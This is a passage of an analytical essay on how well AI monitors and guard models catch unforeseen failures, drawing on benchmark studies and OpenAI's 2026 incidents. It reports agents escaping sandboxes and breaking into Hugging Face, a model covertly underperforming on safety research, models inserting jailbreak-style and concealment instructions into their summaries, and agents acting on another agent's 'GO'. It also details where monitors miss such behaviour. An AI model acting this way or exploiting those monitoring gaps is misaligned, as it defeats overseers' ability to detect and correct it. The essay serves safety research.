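| False claims about tools | 1,458 | A tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that it has created the playlist |
| Hidden tool use | 1,488 | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's data to a third party |
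| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code that lets an attacker tamper with a database |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's written reasoning plans to harm the user without arousing suspicion |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant lavishes praise on a user who claims to have committed murders |
| Controlling behaviour | 1,499 | The assistant subtly steers the user towards self-destructive choices |

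To check that the training data lacked these failures, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge search samples for each one. It found most of them in 1.4% or less of the safe-or-unsafe conversations, but it found jailbreaks in 2.9% and controlling behaviour in 7.8%. They attribute most of these matches to false positives, but the examples they print show the judge missing failures in the test data. Their guard model detected controlling behaviour better than any other omitted failure, so the training data may have contained some of it.

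The main comparison uses guard models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The researchers also combined the guard model with two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. The first measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The second applies the anomaly score described earlier, the Mahalanobis distance, to the guard model's final activations. The combined score is

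combined score = guard score + λ · detector score

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on known kinds of unsafe conversation, so no example of an omitted failure influenced the setting. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations:

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
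| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
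| Average of the seven omitted failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's headline averages cover all eight rows, including the kinds of failure included in training. For only the kinds left out, adding both detectors raised average recall from about 31% to 39%. Nearly all of this gain came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour.

The guard model flagged insecure code and false claims about tools less often than it flagged ordinary safe conversations. For the false claims, the researchers suggest that the model may have learned that conversations with tool calls are safe, because tool calls in the training data always succeed and carry a safe label. The perplexity detector did not help, because it averages over the whole conversation. Flattery is surprising nearly throughout, but a lie about a tool adds only a few surprising words to a long, ordinary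 exchange.

The format of the conversations probably explains part of the pattern too. The guard model's average recall was 57% on the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, which use the same kind of prompt as the training data, and 12% on the other four sets, whose prompts look different. The benchmark therefore does not fully separate the effect of an unfamiliar harm from the effect of an unfamiliar format.

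Two other approaches did worse on average. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average recall of 37.1%, because the five tended to make the same mistakes. A model trained only to follow instructions, which scored conversations against written principles, averaged 18.2%, because it gave a few safe conversations very bad scores and this forced the threshold up. But it caught 14.7% of hidden tool use, more than any other method. With each of the other five base models, the same approach caught nothing at this threshold.

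### The cost of flagging unfamiliar conversations

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with the perplexity detector, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector, and 97.8% with both. If one in 100 safe conversations were this unfamiliar, adding the Mahalanobis detector would roughly double a company's false alarms.

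Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. Developers can reduce a known source of false alarms with only a few examples, though 7.6% is still well above the 1% target. The added conversations could also make the detector less likely to flag dangerous conversations in Swahili, but the benchmark has none with which to test this.

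The detectors helped less at a stricter threshold. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 0.5% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model's average recall over all eight sets was 33.7%, and the detectors raised it to between 34.9% and 36.0%. With a limit of 2%, they raised it from 44.1% to between 48.2% and 56.3%. The test included only 2,160 ordinary safe conversations, of which 0.5% is about 11, so it is too small to try much stricter thresholds.

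Using a larger guard model did not make up for the lack of detectors. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model without detectors averaged 36.0%. Without detectors, none of the six guard models caught any insecure code.

### Training on more kinds of failure

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, which might help them detect kinds missing from their training data. To test this, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven omitted kinds to the training data and measured recall on the seventh.

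Recall could rise simply because two failures are alike, as the two kinds of tool deception are. The researchers therefore also trained separate guard models, each with one added failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. If the single model trained on all six failures does better than this, the variety itself has probably helped. These are the results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma:

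| Failure tested | No added failures | Any of six models with one added failure each | One model with six added failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

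Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. It improved results on scheming with all six base models, but it did not improve results on hidden tool use with every model.

Their comparison may understate the benefit of variety. Each of the six separate models flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%, while the single model flags only 1%. On the failure left out of training, the single model's recall averaged 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model and 39% for the original with both detectors. Some of that gain comes from similarity between the failures, but it would still help a developer if the next real failure resembled an earlier one. Insecure code was not similar enough to any of the other failures, and recall on it stayed below 2%.

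### Why a new source is not a new kind

Many studies leave out a source of data instead of a kind of failure. Data sets differ in writing style, format and the model that produced them, so an overseer can fail on a new source even when the failures in it are familiar. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier used a language model's activations to identify which of 18 data sets a prompt came from. It was right about 95% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. If most of one data set is malicious, an overseer can score well by recognising the data set.

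Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, brought together eleven public data sets on reward hacking, with 92,761 entries in six categories. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five sources and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for six sources:

| Source left out | Cases | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
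| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Fine-tuning improved AUROC on five of the six sources and raised the average, but without the Jozdien source the average change would be about −0.005. The fine-tuned model was also much more confident in some of its wrong answers, which makes its scores harder to use as probabilities.

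Most categories of reward hacking appear in several of these sources, so by the researchers' classification only two of the six tests left a whole category out of training. Reward tampering (altering the code that calculates the score) occurs only in Countdown-Code, and deception occurs only in MALT. AUROC rose in both tests. The one large fall was on School of Reward Hacks, although both of its categories were in the training data, so in this experiment an unfamiliar source hurt detection more than an unfamiliar category did. Two categories are too few to generalise from, and the model could already detect reward tampering almost perfectly before fine-tuning.

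Changing the answer format between training and testing hurt performance even more. A model fine-tuned on free-form answers reached an AUROC of 0.997 on other free-form answers but only 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, where the model had scored 0.587 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers lowered AUROC on free-form ones from 0.783 to 0.492.

Quan and colleagues also tested larger commercial and open models without fine-tuning them. Two of the data sources, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other sources, and their recall was about 25 to 28 points lower. Tool use may not be the cause, because the two groups of sources also differ in length, type of hack and labelling method.

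These four models did worst on environment exploitation, such as changing a time limit so that a test passes. Their accuracies were 54% to 72%. The category has at most 43 cases, so even the 72% has a margin of error of about 13 points. All the cases come from MALT and TRACE, so the low accuracy may be due to the sources rather than the behaviour.

### New overseen models and new mixtures

Researchers can also leave the model being overseen out of the monitor's training data. *LEMON* (2026) trains monitors to detect false statements and jailbreaks from the internal workings of five language models, then tests them on a sixth. This is useful to a company about to release a new model, but the monitors have already trained on the types of misbehaviour they are tested on.

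Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, changed how thoroughly a model had learned to cheat. They fine-tuned two versions each of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One version learned only from ordinary instructions and the other only from School of Reward Hacks. An activation monitor learned to tell the two versions apart. The researchers then tested it on versions whose training data mixed the two sources, using GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers as the correct labels. The table gives F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

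| Share of reward-hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The mixed versions were not consistently harder than the fully hacking ones. This is encouraging, because a real model would probably misbehave only some of the time, and a developer could create the two extremes for training.

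The scores are hard to interpret, however. F1 depends on how many of the answers were hacks. If 80% were, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The training labels also recorded which version of the model produced an answer, not whether that answer was a hack, so the monitor may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning on School of Reward Hacks. That would explain why its average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data. Since every version learned from the same collection of hacks, the test does not cover a new kind of failure.

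### Overseers that can read a description

Feng and colleagues' guard models receive no instructions, so they can rely only on their general knowledge and the boundary they learned in training. A language model with a prompt can also use a description of a failure that is missing from its training examples.

Fine-tuning does not always preserve this ability. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on kinds of misbehaviour that are easy to produce, then tested it on specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in a task. Training on safety violations in code raised recall on those violations from 41% to 100%, but the model caught only 14% of specification gaming in code. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples lowered recall on specification gaming from 51% to 30%. False alarms also fell overall, so recall may have dropped partly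 because the model became less likely to flag anything. A version trained on sycophancy missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but it flagged 64% to 93% of the harmless cases.

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) found better transfer between related tasks. They trained Qwen3 models to recognise conversations in which a user wants help with a cyberattack, then asked them whether AI agents in ControlArena had carried out harmful side tasks. This training produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on ControlArena itself. Training on chemical harm or on the sentiment of film reviews helped less. When they combined cyberattack and ControlArena data, additional cyberattack examples still helped when they outnumbered the agent examples 14 to 1. A developer with a few real cases of sabotage could therefore supplement them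 with plentiful examples of a related harm.

The prompt in these tests described the omitted behaviour in detail, including sabotage, side tasks and attempts to evade monitoring. Some fine-tuned models stopped following their prompts. One model trained on harmful requests still tended to answer yes to them when its prompt asked whether the user was French. Another, trained on cyberattacks, began flagging chemical harm and misinformation as well, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. That is an error when the prompt is meant to be narrow, but a broader idea of harm could help a model flag unforeseen failures. Further training on general instructions largely removed both problems.

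*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* (2025) describes an earlier test of prompted monitors. The researchers compared nine prompts on sabotage in four ControlArena settings, combined the best parts of the top three, and chose the best pairing of prompt and model. The winning monitor had an AUROC of 0.993 on the sabotage data. It also did well on a different behaviour in a different setting, scoring 0.939 on reward hacking in SWEBench, a set of software repair tasks.

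But this monitor's prompt already covered reward hacking. It told the monitor to look for agents that exploit weaknesses in evaluation and change how success is measured. The monitor could also read the agents' reasoning when the model exposed it.

The labels may have favoured the monitor too. Language models helped find labelling errors, and the researchers acknowledge that these models probably share blind spots with the monitor. The monitor also found scheming that the first round of SWEBench labelling had missed, so the researchers changed their labelling method. They kept two other data sets aside for later tests.

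### How well a known failure can represent an unknown one

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew about the failure they left out, and could describe it, produce hundreds of examples and recognise a correct verdict. A failure that nobody has imagined may be harder to recognise. The scheming conversations in MOOD, for instance, contain an explicit statement of the harmful plan, yet the best combination of guard model and detectors in the main comparison missed nearly half of them. A model that schemed without writing down its plan would probably be harder to catch.

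The underlying language model has probably also read about the omitted failure in pretraining. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that guard models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training. The guard models' low recall on several failures supports this argument, because general knowledge was not enough to detect them. However, these results do not show how much pretraining contributed to recall on jailbreaks or sycophancy.

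Outsiders have few ways to check whether a model's training data included the test cases. *Task Contamination* (2023) tested whether language models could reproduce database names from a benchmark that were not in the prompt. Models that reproduced more of the benchmark's examples exactly also tended to score higher on it. This check works when a model has to generate the test material. An overseer only classifies what it receives, so a developer cannot use the check to tell whether the overseer's pretraining data included the same cases with their correct labels. Quan and colleagues ensured that no prompt appeared in both the training and test data, but they could not rule out paraphrases or earlier exposure in pretraining.

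A good result in these experiments is weaker evidence than a bad one. An overseer that recognises an omitted failure may be relying on knowledge it would not have of a truly new one. If it misses a failure that people have discussed for years, there is little reason to expect it to do better on one nobody has discussed. However, MOOD's bad results may not apply to commercial guard models, which are trained on far more kinds of failure than MOOD's were.

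Testing only a few kinds of failure also limits the conclusions, however many conversations each test set contains. The guard model's recall on the seven failures in MOOD ranged from 0% to 83%. Even if those seven were a random sample of future failures, the average recall on new kinds could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 61%. The researchers did not choose them at random, and several closely resemble one another.

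Researchers could make the test stricter by having a separate team choose the omitted failure and keep it secret until the overseer is finished. They could also use a language model whose pretraining ended before anyone described the failure.

Another option is to split the data by date. *JailbreaksOverTime* covers ten months of prompts, so a detector can be trained on earlier prompts and tested on the new attacks that followed. A detector that learned from one month of human labels, and afterwards from its own verdicts, did as well as one with correct labels for all the data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a companion system that signals when incoming attacks have changed enough to require new training data. This approach suits jailbreaks because users attempt them constantly, but catastrophic actions by AI agents are too rare to fill a monthly test set. A test arranged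 by date also includes only the failures that somebody eventually noticed.

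## What the record of deployed monitoring shows

Unlike researchers, who choose which failure to leave out of an experiment, a company that monitors its own agents can't control how they will fail. OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than any other company, and in 2026 its agents failed in several ways that its staff had not planned for. The incident records show which failures were unmonitored and which ones a monitor read and let pass.

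### OpenAI's monitoring before and after the break-in

By March 2026 OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. The monitor was a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read an agent's conversation, reasoning and tool calls after the agent had acted. IT Brief UK reported that the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation had triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for failures such as coherent scheming. The company had seen those failures only in synthetic tests.

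"Tens of millions" means at least 20 million. If the monitor could recognise every severe case, finding none would put their rate below about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. If it could recognise only one in ten, that limit would be ten times higher, and if it could recognise none, the lack of alerts would put no limit on the rate. OpenAI had no real severe cases to test how many the monitor could recognise.

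The reassuring count also came mostly from internal coding work. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which grew out of research runs, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on that work and not on research.

The system that OpenAI described on October 29 covers much more. It includes every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal traffic from the coding tool Codex, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). NDTV Profit describes four stages:

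1. Activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts more false alarms in return.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read earlier transcripts and run code in a sealed-off environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a quick response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
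4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. That model runs after every turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work because its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, is filling up. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. For outside customers, the system can pause a conversation but does not routinely send it to OpenAI's staff.

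OpenAI does not use these monitors' verdicts to calculate the reward. A training attempt that a monitor flags keeps its reward and stays in the training data, so the agent gains nothing by hiding from the monitor. But training also keeps reinforcing a successful hack until somebody repairs the task. In one case that OpenAI found after the break-in, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing tool, copied the original into its submission and earned a positive reward.

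### Reviewing traffic that the probes pass

The reviewing model also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. OpenAI includes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Probes may give a new kind of failure a low score, but random sampling gives all unflagged traffic the same chance of review.

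For a single event, that chance is only 5%. Suppose the probes miss a failure *k* times, each in a separately sampled piece of traffic, and the reviewing model recognises a share *r* of the cases it reads. The chance of catching the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.05·*r*)ᵏ

| Times the probes miss the failure | Reviewer recognises every case | Reviewer recognises 80% | Reviewer recognises 10% |
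|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 91% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 39% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

Even with a perfect reviewer, an average of 19 cases go undetected before one is caught. Random review is therefore useful for failures that recur, such as agents leaving notes for one another on a shared server, but it offers little protection against an act that does all its damage the first time. A larger sample would help, but a reviewer that cannot recognise the failure would miss it even if it read everything.

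After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model* (2026) reports. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. If each incident was a single run, a random 5% sample of the runs would have had only a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

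A random sample also helps estimate how much the probes miss. Suppose they pass a million trajectories, and the reviewer reads a random 50,000 of these and finds three dangerous ones. The million then probably contained about 60. If the reviewer finds none, the developer can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than 59, assuming the reviewer would have recognised any in the sample. Any cases the reviewer finds are especially useful for training the next probe, because they are real examples that the current one misses.

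### How three failures came to light

OpenAI's monitors played a different part in each of these failures:

| Failure | What the monitors did | How OpenAI found out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | They were not running on these evaluations | A security tool flagged unusual requests to internal systems | July 19, 11 days after the agents regained internet access |
| Escape to the internet during a training run | They flagged it | The monitors raised an alert | September 20, within 15 minutes |
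| GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work on safety research | They mostly did not flag it | Researchers noticed that their projects were going badly | August 20, an unknown time after it began |

During the break-in, people had chances to recognise what was happening, but the monitors had none. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reaching the internet and using Artifactory, the package server, as a message board. On June 27, a security tool detected agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the probing to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.

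Artifactory failed on July 4, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the known vulnerabilities and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents regained internet access on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

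OpenAI already had a suitable monitor in auto-review, which checks a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. When the company later tried it on records of the break-in, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI had left such safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them, so better training data for the monitors would not have helped.

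By September, OpenAI was also monitoring training. That month, a model used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) reports that the monitoring was designed in August to raise alerts within 30 minutes. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction.

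### A failure that the monitors read but did not recognise

Monitoring covered the sessions in which Astra underperformed but failed to recognise the underperformance. OpenAI's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes sessions in which Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of them, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work. An honest but clumsy agent might do any of these things, so a monitor reading one session has little evidence to distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest mistakes.

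OpenAI confirmed the problem by comparing many attempts. It built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, a difference that can't be seen in any single trajectory.

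The company then removed suspicious attempts to see how much of the gap they explained. These are the figures that IT之家 gives:

| Attempts left out of the comparison | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those with a stated decision to conceal the withholding of help | 4.7 points |
| Also those with even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that caught every stated decision to hold back would therefore have addressed only a small part of the gap. Signs of doubt are much more informative, but flagging them would produce many false alarms. In employees' everyday use, doubt appeared in 7.9% of Astra's reasoning on safety-related tasks, while a stated decision to covertly withhold help appeared in 0.25%. That is more than 30 alerts for every stated decision, though some of the other alerts may reflect covert underperformance that Astra never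 put into words.

An automated grader from OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage may have contributed to the problem. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during that stage, and in certain tests the grader scored covertly reduced help above both open refusal and complete work. OpenAI has not established that the grader caused the behaviour. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

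Flag counts gave a misleading impression of covert underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was worse than Sol on covert underperformance, since Sol showed essentially no gap on the paired tasks. OpenAI warned in its documentation for Astra's release, which Transformer quotes, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

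Some failures leave no trace in an agent's later actions. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* (2026) describes a model that inserted an unrelated instruction while summarising its progress on a coding task. The instruction, worded like a jailbreak, told the model that it did not answer to corporations or governments. The model then resumed the task without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI observed no change in its behaviour, so a monitor that looked only for harmful actions would have found none.

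An agent relies on such summaries once the original text is gone. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions to its summaries about how to conceal its mistakes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (2026). The reviewing model in the October system runs whenever an agent writes a summary, so it could catch such instructions, but only if it treats an odd passage as a problem even when nothing harmful follows from it.

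### Replaying the break-in

OpenAI has tested its improved monitoring on records of the Hugging Face agents. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the real attack reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this warning would have given staff time to intervene.

A replay is a sensible way to check that an alarm passes through every stage quickly enough and that later changes have not broken anything, but it is poor evidence of how well the monitors would catch a new kind of failure. OpenAI had already used its investigation of the break-in to improve the monitors' recall on the behaviours involved, so the replay resembles a test on training data.

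The incident also counts as roughly one example, even though it involved many agents. They read one another's notes, shared stolen passwords and reused the same exploits, so a monitor that recognises one of them will probably recognise many. The replay also can't show how the agents would have responded to an intervention. If staff had paused the first group, others might have looked for another way out.

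These agents' reasoning was also unusually easy to interpret. They described their exploits in it as they found them, and some noted that what they were doing was probably unauthorised. OpenAI found that they were highly explicit even about trying to deceive the automated graders. Astra made no such statements when it underperformed. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. That month, its researchers noticed the Astra sessions, most of which its monitors had passed.

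The September escape is better evidence than the replay, because it happened live and the model used a different route. But it was another escape to the internet, and by then the monitors were looking for those. One detection in one attempt is compatible with any recall above 5%, at 95% confidence. The record would also not include an escape that nobody detected.

Developers can also go beyond replaying a known incident by varying the conditions around it. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* recommends thinking of tests as covering a range of conditions, and traces an escape to a part of that range that testers had explored too little. A developer might list whether a task is solvable, whether agents share a server, whether the internet is blocked and whether the agent can work for days. These four conditions give 16 combinations, and the break-in occurred in the one where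 every condition was at its risky setting. Such a grid can reveal new combinations of the listed conditions, but it cannot include a condition that nobody has thought of. The essay also says that it does not deal with a model that strategically chooses how to defeat the tests.

### Synthetic attacks and staff reports as evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks when they have no real incidents of a behaviour to replay. GovAI argues that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how often the attacks reach a human reviewer. The two rates can differ because later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

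The losses can add up. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, its monitor flags 95% of attacks, later filters keep 80% of the flagged ones, and human reviewers escalate 70% of what they see:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 48%

A company that published only the monitor's result would report 95%, although people would act on fewer than half of the attacks.

GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish separate figures for the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reaches human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends that companies report how long detection takes, since an alert that arrives after the damage is of limited use, and that they make the synthetic attacks realistic. OpenAI has published some of this information, including which workloads it monitors and the detection times for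 particular incidents.

An example shows why GovAI gives little weight to the fact that OpenAI's monitor flagged everything employees had reported. Suppose there are 100 cases of misbehaviour, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and 20 of the subtle ones, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones. The monitor has flagged everything employees reported, but its recall is only 40%.

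A standard method for estimating a total from two overlapping searches makes the same mistake. It multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

40 × 10 / 10 = 40

This suggests that there were only 40 cases and that the monitor found them all. The method assumes that a case found in one search is no more likely to be found in the other, but employees and monitors both find obvious cases more easily. The Astra sessions later provided a counterexample, in which employees noticed behaviour that the monitors had mostly passed.

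GovAI knew of no company other than OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about its offline monitoring, which leaves out Google DeepMind. The public record therefore mainly reflects one company's failures and how openly it reports them. A company that disclosed no incidents might have better-behaved agents, weaker monitors or a stricter publication policy.

### Searching for failures that nobody has listed

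A company can look for signs that something has gone wrong without specifying what. Sheahan starts from conversations in which a ChatGPT user's mood worsens. Where users' settings allow it, language models search past conversations for anything the assistant did that might explain the change. They quote their evidence, rate the severity from 0 to 7, and group similar cases so that people can see patterns.

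In one conversation, the assistant kept promising to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the assistant's code removed entire rows without a warning or a backup. Because the request was ambiguous, reading the code alone might not have revealed the problem, which became clear when the user reported that all the data had gone.

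Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful but weak guide to which conversations to read. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations and violations are twice as common there as elsewhere, those conversations contain about 18% of all violations, and a search limited to them would miss the other 82%.

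As a check, the method was used to compare GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and it found differences that OpenAI already knew about without being told what to expect. For example, it found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. These traits are common, so finding them is weak evidence that the method can find rare failures.

A user's mood is also an unreliable sign of successful deception, because a user who has not noticed any harm has no reason to be upset. But it could help detect failures like Astra's. The researchers whose projects had stalled were dissatisfied, so a search for frustrated staff might have led to the same sessions even though the monitors had not flagged them.

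OpenAI can also look for trends across a training run. When it reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face agents, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Tracking only the total would have missed this rise. The review used monitors that OpenAI had improved after the incident, so it does not show that the company could have detected the rise at the time.

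Ordinary traffic may contain no examples of the rarest failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents with large computing budgets that try to provoke these failures. An auditor changes a task or its environment, watches how the model responds, and uses the result to choose its next attempt. It is similar to the adversary that Christiano proposed in 2016, except that the auditor looks for misbehaviour in simulated or controlled settings, where misbehaviour can do less harm.

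The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that blocked them. Models also tried to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI uses such cases to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. If a finding exposes a gap in its existing tests, staff verify the finding and build a fixed test for comparing later models.

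OpenAI has also based new tests and training on the break-in. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI now tests whether its models carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, and is building training tasks that teach them to distrust such requests. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which its earlier tests had not ensured.

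A fixed test can lose its value as models get better at noticing invented data and inconsistent tool responses. OpenAI tries to make tests more realistic by having a new model continue real conversations from a recorded point. For agents, another language model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the code and the original tool responses. A mistake in the simulation can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

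It is hard to predict how a model's awareness of being tested affects the results. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even where the measured rates differed from those in real use.

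Auditors have the same difficulty, and they must also recognise a failure when it occurs. They can check the files for stolen credentials or false records, but to detect work that is slightly worse than it should be, they need something to compare it with, as OpenAI's researchers did with Astra. If an auditor finds nothing, the developer cannot tell from that result alone whether the model behaves well, or whether the auditor tried the wrong situations or missed a failure that occurred.
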